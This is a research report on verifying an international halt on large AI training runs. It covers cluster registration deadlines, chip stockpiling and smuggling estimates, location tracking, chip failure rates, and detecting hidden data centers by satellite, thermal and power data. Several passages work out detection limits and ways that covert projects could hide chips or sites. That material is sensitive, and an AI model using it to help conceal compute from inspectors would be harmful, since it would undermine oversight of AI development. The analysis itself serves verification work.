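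### MIRI's registration timetable

Scher and colleagues propose starting with the largest clusters, which can reach the compute thresholds fastest and are the easiest to find. On day 1, the authorities would begin monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100e and send staff to the main data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. They would extend monitoring to clusters above 1,000 H100e by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and above 16 within two years. Most of the largest sites could keep operating where they are, while clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move to secure facilities.

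The team calculated how long clusters of each size would take to reach its two thresholds. It assumed the chips run at their full rated FP16 speed, so the table adds a column for a more realistic 40% utilization.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Days to 10^22 FLOP, full speed | Days to 10^24 FLOP, full speed | Days to 10^24 FLOP, 40% utilization | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Day 1 |
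| 10,000 | 0.012 | 1.2 | 2.9 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 29 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 116.9 | 292 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 730.7 | 1,827 | Year 2 |
| 1 | 116.9 | 11,691 | 29,228 | Never |

Each group's deadline is close to the time its smallest cluster would need, at full speed, to finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, so larger clusters in the group could finish one before the deadline. At 40% utilization, an owner of 9,000 H100e could finish three such runs by its deadline on day 10, and an owner of 90 H100e could finish two by its deadline at two years. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the time each run takes.

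A run of 10^24 FLOP is small by current standards. To reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, a cluster of 10,000 H100e would need most of a year, and one of 1,000 would need about eight years. The clusters due for registration on day 1 therefore matter most for stopping new frontier models. A delay of some months with the small ones would probably do little harm, at least until algorithmic progress makes small runs more dangerous.

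The day 1 target looks achievable in the United States, given how few companies own most of the chips, but it depends on a lot of earlier work. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be tracking all clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement takes effect, and no government is known to do this today. Public tracking is also incomplete. *AI Chip Owners* reports that Epoch AI's public map of large data centers covers only a minority of the world's stock. The MIRI team expects that a few sites hold the vast majority of chips, based on a curve fitted to the data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If there are more mid-sized clusters than the curve predicts, the first day's work will cover less of the stock.

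The later deadlines will get harder to meet as chips improve. An Nvidia B200 chip counts as more than two H100e, so a single server with eight of them exceeds the 16 H100e limit, and six or seven racks of 72 chips total about 1,000 H100e. Inspectors would be looking for a few racks in an office building or a university basement by day 10 and for individual servers after day 100, and two years seems optimistic for finding the servers.

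A government can meet every registration deadline and still leave out a site on purpose. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful for checks by other countries at every cluster size down to 16 H100e, because even secret government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. They expect foreign intelligence work to continue after the second year. The timetable therefore seems realistic for registering the chips that governments are willing to declare, but it could take much longer to become confident that nothing is missing.

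### Stockpiling before a halt

A government that expects a halt can buy chips while they are still legal and leave some of them undeclared. It would have plenty of warning. The Chip Security Act, a fairly modest US bill on tracking exported chips, came before Congress in May 2025, is still not law 19 months later, and would allow another year before its main requirement applied. A treaty between rival powers would probably take longer. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which the United States and China first issue joint declarations, exchange yearly confidential disclosures and test inspection methods on each other, and only then adopt the halt. These steps would build trust, but they would also give every participant advance notice to stock up.

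A stockpile could grow quickly at current production rates. If total sales reach 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, about 30 million of those will have been sold this year. Someone who set aside one in a thousand of this year's chips would have 30,000 H100e, enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

Huawei, for example, legally stockpiled HBM, mainly from Samsung, before the American restrictions of December 2024. The prospect of a ban gave it a reason to buy more than it needed at the time. But Huawei was already cut off from TSMC, so it ordered nearly three million processor dies through a proxy company.

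In both cases Huawei stored components, which a registry could easily miss, rather than finished chips. ChinaTalk's count of Ascend chips accounts for about 1.9 million dies. If all of those came from TSMC, up to a million dies could be left over, enough for as many as 500,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, or 385,000 H100e. The real number is probably lower because some dies fail in packaging. An inspector who counted only finished chips would miss all the leftover dies, so a halt would need to cover stocks of dies and HBM as well.

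Chinese companies also imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips, about 220,000 H100e, between the chip's launch in 2024 and the American ban in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It is unclear how much of this was stockpiling and how much was ordinary demand. The same ambiguity would arise in a halt, because a company hoarding chips looks much like one that is growing.

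The best countermeasure is to start keeping records long before the halt. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server makers, which would reveal many earlier purchases. The coalition could also make the duty to declare chips apply retroactively from the day talks began. This would work fairly well for Nvidia chips, whose sellers are outside China, but poorly for Huawei's.

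### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to China

Smuggled chips are harder to trace than stockpiled ones because the sales records list the wrong buyer. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of the AI computing capacity in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

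The researchers reached this estimate in two ways, one using evidence of diversion and the other using evidence of resale, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. They used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values for each uncertain quantity many times to see the spread of results.

#### Diversion

The diversion estimate is based on allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The 12 alleged cases cover about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Some cases are tiny, such as one involving a college student with six chips, while two account for almost 90% of the computing power.

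The larger case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. The Justice Department accuses several employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed servers on to China through brokers. This would be about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors give a figure only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth reached China, but they allege that most of the front company's servers ended up there. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

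The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 are mostly of the newer Blackwell generation and come to about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI allowed for anywhere from none to all of them having gone to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections and that the Justice Department is investigating. At the same hearing, Huang acknowledged for the first time that people were smuggling Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we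 learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

The researchers then adjusted the total for false or exaggerated reports and for smuggling that nobody had noticed. In simplified form:

*chips smuggled = chips alleged × accuracy of the reports ÷ share of smuggling detected*

The estimate uses a median accuracy of 80% and a median detection rate of 25%. With the midpoints of the Supermicro and Megaspeed ranges, the alleged total is about 190,000 H100e, and the formula gives about 600,000. The full simulation has a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

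The detection rate affects this calculation more than any other input, and it is mostly a guess. The researchers drew on estimates that 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. They argue that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. Their main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. In the simplified calculation, a 10% rate would mean 1.5 million smuggled H100e, and an 80% rate would mean 190,000.

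#### Resale

The resale estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal and sellers advertise fairly openly. Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops offering the chips and spoke to 11 of them. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

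Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold in a year. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and widened the range to 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. It assumed that a seller could move 204 to 12,000 chips a year, but allowed for much larger sellers while the H20 ban was in force, from April to July 2025, because the Financial Times had found one that moved almost $400 million worth in that period. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scaled the result up to include the rest. The resulting estimate had a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

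The combined estimate is a weighted average that gives more weight to diversion. Its interval is narrower relative to its median than either of the other two, which makes the evidence look somewhat better than it is, because the two methods share some sources and may count several of the same chips. The upper end of the interval should be taken seriously.

#### Other estimates

Two earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one for 2024, and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria extended their work to 2025.

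| H100e smuggled (90% interval) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total through 2025 | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer when measured in number of chips, at 378,000 for CNAS and ChinaTalk together and 466,000 for Epoch AI. Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting both support, while ChinaTalk assumed more of them were H100s.

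The three studies agree, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. Only the diversion evidence is really new, and it makes a very low total unlikely because the documented allegations alone come to nearly 300,000 H100e.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100e, is large enough to matter for a halt, since that many chips in one place could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days. But the chips are scattered, and many sellers deal in dozens or hundreds at a time. A covert project that wanted 29,000 H100e might therefore have to buy from a hundred different owners, any of whom could reveal the project. Large diversions are more worrying, because the front company in the Supermicro case handled enough chips for several projects of that size.

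### Smuggling during a halt

Smugglers today depend on new chips. They buy from companies that have just received a delivery, and about half of the chips they smuggled in 2025 were the latest generation. If a halt stopped production, or sent all new chips straight to declared sites, smugglers could draw only on the existing stock.

A ban on all new chips would make smuggling both more profitable and more difficult. Smuggled chips already sell for up to twice their original price, and a full ban would presumably push prices much higher. After the United States banned the H20 in 2025, smugglers brought in over $1 billion worth of chips in about three months. But during a halt, anyone who took chips from a declared site would leave a gap in the inventory, and the owner would have to deceive inspectors for years, whereas a smuggler today only has to deceive a seller once, at delivery.

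Paperwork and a single visit are not enough, though. One broker in Epoch AI's list arranged such a large order for a Chinese appliance company that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but the smuggling total still includes those chips. Inspectors would have to return and match serial numbers.

If China joined the halt, it could offer an amnesty to owners of smuggled chips and pay them to hand the chips over. This might work well with private owners, who have generally broken American law but not Chinese law. Scher and colleagues suggest buying the chips outright or letting owners keep them at monitored sites with subsidized electricity. If these offers brought in 90% of the 660,000 H100e, the remaining 66,000 would still be enough for two 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP, but they would be split among many owners.

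An amnesty does nothing if the Chinese government itself is hiding chips. Smuggled chips would suit a state project well because their sales records point to Malaysia or Singapore. If China stayed outside the halt, the coalition could only stop further smuggling. It should assume that China has all the smuggled chips and plan for the upper part of the range.

### Registries, location checks and the chip bills

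Nobody keeps a global registry of AI chips. Chipmakers know whom they sold to, cloud companies know what they own, and export officials know what they licensed, but these records are separate. Comparing them can expose discrepancies without any new technology. In the Megaspeed case, Bloomberg's reporters found the apparent shortfall of about 50,000 chips by comparing import figures with Nvidia's count at the sites. But Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, so a registry would need inspectors with a legal right to enter data centers.

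Location verification could reduce the number of visits. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. With a server nearby, this method is precise enough to determine whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which building it is in.

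It also cannot find a chip that has gone offline. A covert project would disconnect its chips from the internet, and the authorities would learn only that the chips had stopped responding. This is still useful, since 29,000 chips that stop responding in the same month would prompt an investigation. But chips also stop responding because they break or sit in storage. Current chips would need a firmware update to respond, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline it. They do not expect such updates to withstand a determined government and treat them mainly as a way to keep track of private owners.

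Industry has disagreed about whether location checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act untested and "potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could carry out the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. On November 30, Nvidia partly settled the matter by announcing that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

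Congress is close to passing the act along with two related bills. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach all three to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but last year Nvidia successfully lobbied to have a similar chip measure removed.

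| Bill | Main provisions as of December 4, 2026 | Use for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad | Would provide part of a registry |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; limits on remote access; 30 days for Congress to block other licenses | Would slow the growth of China's stock |
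| MATCH Act | Limits on chipmaking equipment; US permission required to service restricted machines in China | Would limit new production |

The Chip Security Act matters most for counting existing chips, and its text leaves a lot undecided. Under the version a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department would choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits and location signals, and would have up to a year to require one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) objects that periodic audits need not be random, so owners could move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism seems right. Commerce could easily fix the problem by ordering surprise visits.

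The bill's scope is a bigger limitation for a halt, because it applies only to chips exported from the United States or moved within or between foreign countries. It would not cover chips that stay in America, where most of the world's computing capacity is, Huawei's chips, or most chips already installed abroad. Governments that wanted a halt would have to extend the system to all of these. Still, a working system for exports would give them trained auditors, tested software and several years of delivery records, which they would otherwise have to create during the negotiations.

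### How fast chips fail

Unregistered chips will eventually wear out. If they did so fast enough, a coalition could simply wait for hidden stocks to fail.

The best-known data on chip failures comes from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 models. Over 54 days, a cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions, and Meta attributed roughly half of them to faulty GPUs or their memory. If each of those GPU and memory faults had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail every year.

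The rate of permanent loss is probably much lower. Many of these faults need only a restart, a reseated part or a new cable, and technicians can often repair a server by replacing a component. Operators also record every fault, even those that do no lasting damage, because a single one can halt a run on thousands of chips. The Meta figure is best treated as an upper limit for chips of that type under heavy use, and it is weak evidence of how they behave after five or six years.

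| Chips lost for good each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (a third of the Meta rate) | 86% | 74% |
| 9% (every Meta fault permanent) | 62% | 39% |

Suppose a covert project starts with 40,000 H100e and needs 29,000 for a large run. If 9% of its chips fail each year, it falls below that number after about three and a half years, compared with more than ten years at a 3% failure rate. The project could last longer by keeping spare chips switched off or repairing servers with parts from broken ones. Even at the higher rate, it could finish several 100-day runs before failures became a serious problem.

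There is little evidence on how long AI chips last. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years, that the exact figure is controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were A100s, a model from 2020, so buyers evidently expected useful work from a four-year-old design. Companies tend to retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. In a halt with no new chips, owners would no longer have that reason and would keep the old ones running for as long as they could. The stock is also young, since most of its computing power comes from chips sold in the past two years.

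Attrition could even make a registry less reliable. If 9% of 16 million H100e broke down each year, owners would report 1.4 million failures, and a covert project could get enough chips for a large training run by falsely writing off 2% of that number. Some of the chips that had really failed could also be repaired. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction. Inspectors would need to see each chip and check its serial number before removing it from the registry.

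## Finding undeclared data centers by satellite and power draw

To run chips that are missing from a registry, a covert project needs a building, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph much of the cooling equipment but not the chips inside the building, so an analyst has to estimate the site's power draw from what is visible, and then estimate the number of chips from the power draw.

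### From a satellite image to a chip count

The most useful public guide is Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the estimates behind the group's map of large AI data centers. Its researchers usually start with company announcements, news stories, social media posts and permits rather than satellite images, and these sources often narrow the search to a town or county. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

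To tell a data center from a warehouse or factory, the researchers look for three features together. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators are plainer boxes in rows along the walls. A substation, which converts power from the grid, usually looks like a gray slab covered with equipment in the United States, but in China it is often inside a building. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

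The cooling units then give an estimate of the power. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas turn this into power:

*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

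IT power is the power that servers and network equipment use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to that of its IT equipment. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

The last step converts power into chips:

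*number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)*

For companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.74 to estimate the IT power it needs. A chip rated at 700 watts, like the H100, would then need about 1.2 kW, and 79 MW would run about 65,000 such chips.

The cooling model worked well for a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The permit figure confirms the cooling capacity but not the power draw. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at only 79 MW, so much of the cooling may be spare. An analyst with only the photograph could easily have overestimated the power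 draw.

In theory, a unit's real cooling capacity can be twice or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it, but the errors have been smaller in practice. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it, and the group thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers tuned it on the same reference data. Misidentifying the type of cooling causes larger errors. The researchers once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

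The type of chip is a bigger source of error than the cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the same 79 MW supports 40,000 H100e in Omaha's first building and will support 401,000 in its fifth. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them from the owner's recent purchases and the building's opening date, but an analyst looking at a secret site would know neither the owner nor the purchases. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing and AI policy, argued in 2024 that the number and type of chips are hard to determine from satellite images, according to FAS. They seem to be right about secret sites, though an estimate of the power alone would still be enough to justify an inspection.

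Images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites cars parked at the entrances and colored smears on many of the cooling fans as evidence that a Meta data center was running. The smears appear because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, and a spinning fan moves in between.

### Why Epoch AI's coverage is not a detection rate

Epoch AI launched its map in November 2025 with 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI currently estimates that the share had risen to 46% by December 3, 2026, with a wide 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It now counts 96 sites on the map, with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. Coverage tripled in about a year even though the world's stock of chips more than doubled, so a nonprofit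 can evidently find a large share of that capacity with commercial images and public records.

The 46% comes from a map of companies that are not hiding their data centers, so it does not measure the chance that a satellite search would find a given one. Many of these companies announce their sites, and most have to file public documents. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by the energy data company Cleanview, describes finding 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate project in a Texas permit database, under the name Longhorn Data Center. A government running a covert project would not publish such files, and without them Epoch AI would lose many of its leads.

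The other 54% does not consist of sites that Epoch AI looked for and missed, because the group concentrates on the largest data centers, covers the United States more thoroughly than other countries, and generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Epoch AI says that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

Intelligence agencies have informants, intercepted messages and sharper satellites, so they should find more of the same sites than Epoch AI did. For deliberately disguised sites, their detection rate could be higher or lower than 46%. Measuring it would require a list of hidden AI data centers and a record of which ones the agencies found, and no such list is public.

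### How much power a hidden site would need

Epoch AI's estimates for Omaha show that the power needed for a given amount of computing is falling quickly. Each building has 79 MW of IT power, but the newer ones have far more computing capacity.

| Omaha building | In operation | H100e (8-bit) | kW of IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.6 |
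| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 0.71 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 0.26 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 0.20 |

The site as a whole has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW today, or 1.19 kW per H100e. Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW per H100e. Computing capacity would rise by a factor of 4.5 and power by a factor of 1.7. The 2028 figures depend on guesses about chips that Google has yet to install and about two buildings that Google had not started when Epoch AI last checked the images in May.

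These ratios give the IT power of a hidden site. Cooling and other equipment would add another 20% to 50%.

| Hidden site (H100e) | Omaha's mix today | Omaha's newest building today | Omaha's mix in 2028 | Omaha's fifth building in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 MW | 7 MW | 4 MW | 2 MW |
| 29,000 | 35 MW | 21 MW | 13 MW | 6 MW |
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 71 MW | 44 MW | 20 MW |
| 500,000 | 600 MW | 360 MW | 220 MW | 99 MW |

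The second row shows how many chips are needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Such a run would use about as much power as 20,000 to 30,000 American homes with the chips in Omaha's newest working building, and less than a third as much with the chips planned for 2028.

A covert project would not necessarily have Google's chips. For smuggled Nvidia chips, a better guide to power use is Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis with many of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI lists it at 1.11 million H100e on 946 MW, or 0.85 kW per H100e, and Meta's Eagle Mountain site uses 0.88 kW. At 0.85 kW each, the 29,000 H100e would need about 25 MW. Huawei's chips probably need more power for the same work because SMIC makes them with older technology, so a site using them should be somewhat easier to find.

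A halt that stopped chip production would also stop this trend toward lower power use, because a covert project could hide only chips that already existed. This is a strong reason not to delay. If governments agreed on a halt in late 2028 instead of now, the newest hidden chips could need little more than a quarter as much power as today's newest chips, which would make them harder to find for as long as the halt lasted.

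### The smallest site a satellite can reveal

Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100e or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no use at 100. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, reaches similar limits. They estimate what cooling equipment a site of each size would need, assuming about 1 kW per H100e.

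| Site (H100e) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

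A site of 10,000 H100e stands out because its cooling is unusually large for its building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Such towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so a smaller site would use equipment that is common on other buildings. A site of 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container.

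The evidence for a detection limit of 10 MW is thin. It comes from a test of Joshua Clymer's computer program, which identifies data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the test included no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

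A limit in megawatts will also stay accurate for longer than one in H100e. With Omaha's present mix of chips, 10 MW of IT power runs about 8,400 H100e. The same power runs 14,000 in the newest building and would run 51,000 in the fifth building. By 2028, a site below Clymer's limit could therefore hold many more chips than a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. The MIRI team's rating of "very useful" at 10,000 H100e makes sense for chips from around 2024 but would be too optimistic for these newer chips.

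Searching a whole country for a data center is also much harder than recognizing one in an image. FAS studied sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and still doubted that an analyst could find them from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Identifying their features takes images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less, and seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers takes pixels of about 30 centimeters. At the lowest commercial price FAS gives, $15 per square kilometer, one set of images of China would cost more than $140 million. A government with its own satellites could afford this, but its analysts or software would still have to examine millions of buildings.

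Construction is easier to spot than operation. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and during that time anyone with satellite images can watch crews clear the land, lay foundations and install the cooling. The images are harder to fake than an announcement. The Emirati company Khazna reported in April 2025 that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete, but a satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. During a halt, few companies would have reason to build new data centers, so a new one would attract attention. Analysts could also look back through archived images to see how a suspicious building went up. They would learn less from a converted building like xAI's first Colossus data center, because its main hall was already there, in a former appliance factory in Memphis.

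### Thermal images

Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, which infrared sensors can detect day and night. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day, because data-center chips run and need cooling all the time.

Thermal imaging from satellites has improved recently. In December 2025, the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). Each pixel covered 3.5 meters, enough to pick out cooling systems and substations. The company's HotSat-2 satellite began commercial operations in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). SatVu advertises images that reveal when a data center starts operating,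 often days or weeks before a public announcement (*Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*). DataCentreNews UK reports that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

SatVu has an interest in making this sound easy, and the Rockdale site is one of the largest in the country. There is better evidence on how far the heat spreads. A study of 12 data centers near Tokyo, which used 13 years of thermal satellite images, found almost no warming of the land around them. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) reports that night-time ground temperatures over the buildings barely changed, and that the warming around whole clusters of them stayed below 0.3°C. During the day, the sites were about 2°C cooler than before, because their roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they had replaced. An earlier,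 widely reported paper by a Cambridge-led team had linked data centers to warming of about 2°C on average, at distances of up to 10 kilometers. The Tokyo researchers calculated that this would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centers can release.

The two kinds of image are compatible because a data center's heat leaves through a few vents and cooling towers and does not warm the land much. An analyst therefore cannot expect to find a data center by scanning a region for warm patches. A sharp thermal image is more useful for checking a building that already looks suspicious, or for confirming that a data center is still switched off after its owner agreed to close it.

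Scher and colleagues expect sites above 10,000 H100e to give off distinctive heat. That seems plausible for undisguised sites, but neither Rockdale nor the Tokyo study tested it. At 1,000 H100e, a site's warm exhaust would resemble that of a hospital or supermarket, so thermal images would be little help.

### Electricity, fuel and equipment records

A data center uses a large, steady amount of electricity, while most commercial buildings use much less at night than during the day. Utility records can therefore reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. Without the utility's cooperation, a foreign government would have to get the data another way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, mentions espionage and devices that measure activity on the grid.

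Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring by foreign inspectors as very useful at 10,000 H100e and above, but do not rely on it at 1,000. The rating is a little generous, because a steady load of 10 MW, though visible to a utility, could also belong to a paper mill, a chemical plant, a university or an ordinary data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average mine's 75 MW could power about 88,000 H100e at Colossus 2's ratio. At 1 MW, similar customers also include hotels and cold-storage warehouses, and at 0.1 MW there are millions of them in the United States alone.

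Large sites also need large power lines. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the lines that serve aluminum smelters, which use comparable amounts of power. An operator could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and be visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data center today runs on buried lines.

A site that generates its own power would not appear in the utility's records, but it would need fuel. A site of 100,000 H100e with Omaha's present mix of chips and a PUE of 1.4 would draw 167 MW. Diesel generators with 40% efficiency would burn about a million liters a day to supply it, which would take more than 30 tanker trucks to deliver. A site of 10,000 H100e would need about three trucks a day, as many factories do. Natural gas would arrive by pipeline, but the supplier would have a record of the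 sales, and the turbines could be visible from above. FAS reports that aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, although xAI had permission for only 15. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that private generation may become a weaker sign of concealment, because American policy could make it normal for data centers.

Equipment purchases can also provide leads on undeclared data centers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Baker, proposed monitoring them, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, adds that suppliers could disclose their records privately. A large site needs transformers, backup generators and chillers as well as chips, and a supposed furniture factory should not need dozens of industrial chillers. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, an online proposal modeled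 on anti-money-laundering checks, would automatically search transaction records for suspicious purchases like this. It also describes an existing tool that searches Ukraine's public procurement website to estimate the country's computing capacity.

Nobody seems to have tested how small a site these sales records could reveal. The limit is probably close to the one for satellites, since a data center below 5 to 10 MW can use the same cooling products as a hotel or an office block. The records would also help less against China. It makes its own transformers and generators, so if Beijing were hiding a site, it could hide the sales as well.

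### False alarms and missed sites

Searching for sites of about 10 MW would produce many false alarms. Steel and cement plants give off heat, smelters use a lot of power, and neither visual nor thermal images can reliably distinguish AI chips from other servers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it leaves out many corporate and Chinese sites.

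Inspectors have to visit suspicious sites, and the number of visits may limit the search more than image quality does. Under the draft treaty's challenge inspections, a government must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Each inspection needs unanimous approval from the Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft also allows at most 20 inspections a year in each country, unless the council agrees to change the limit.

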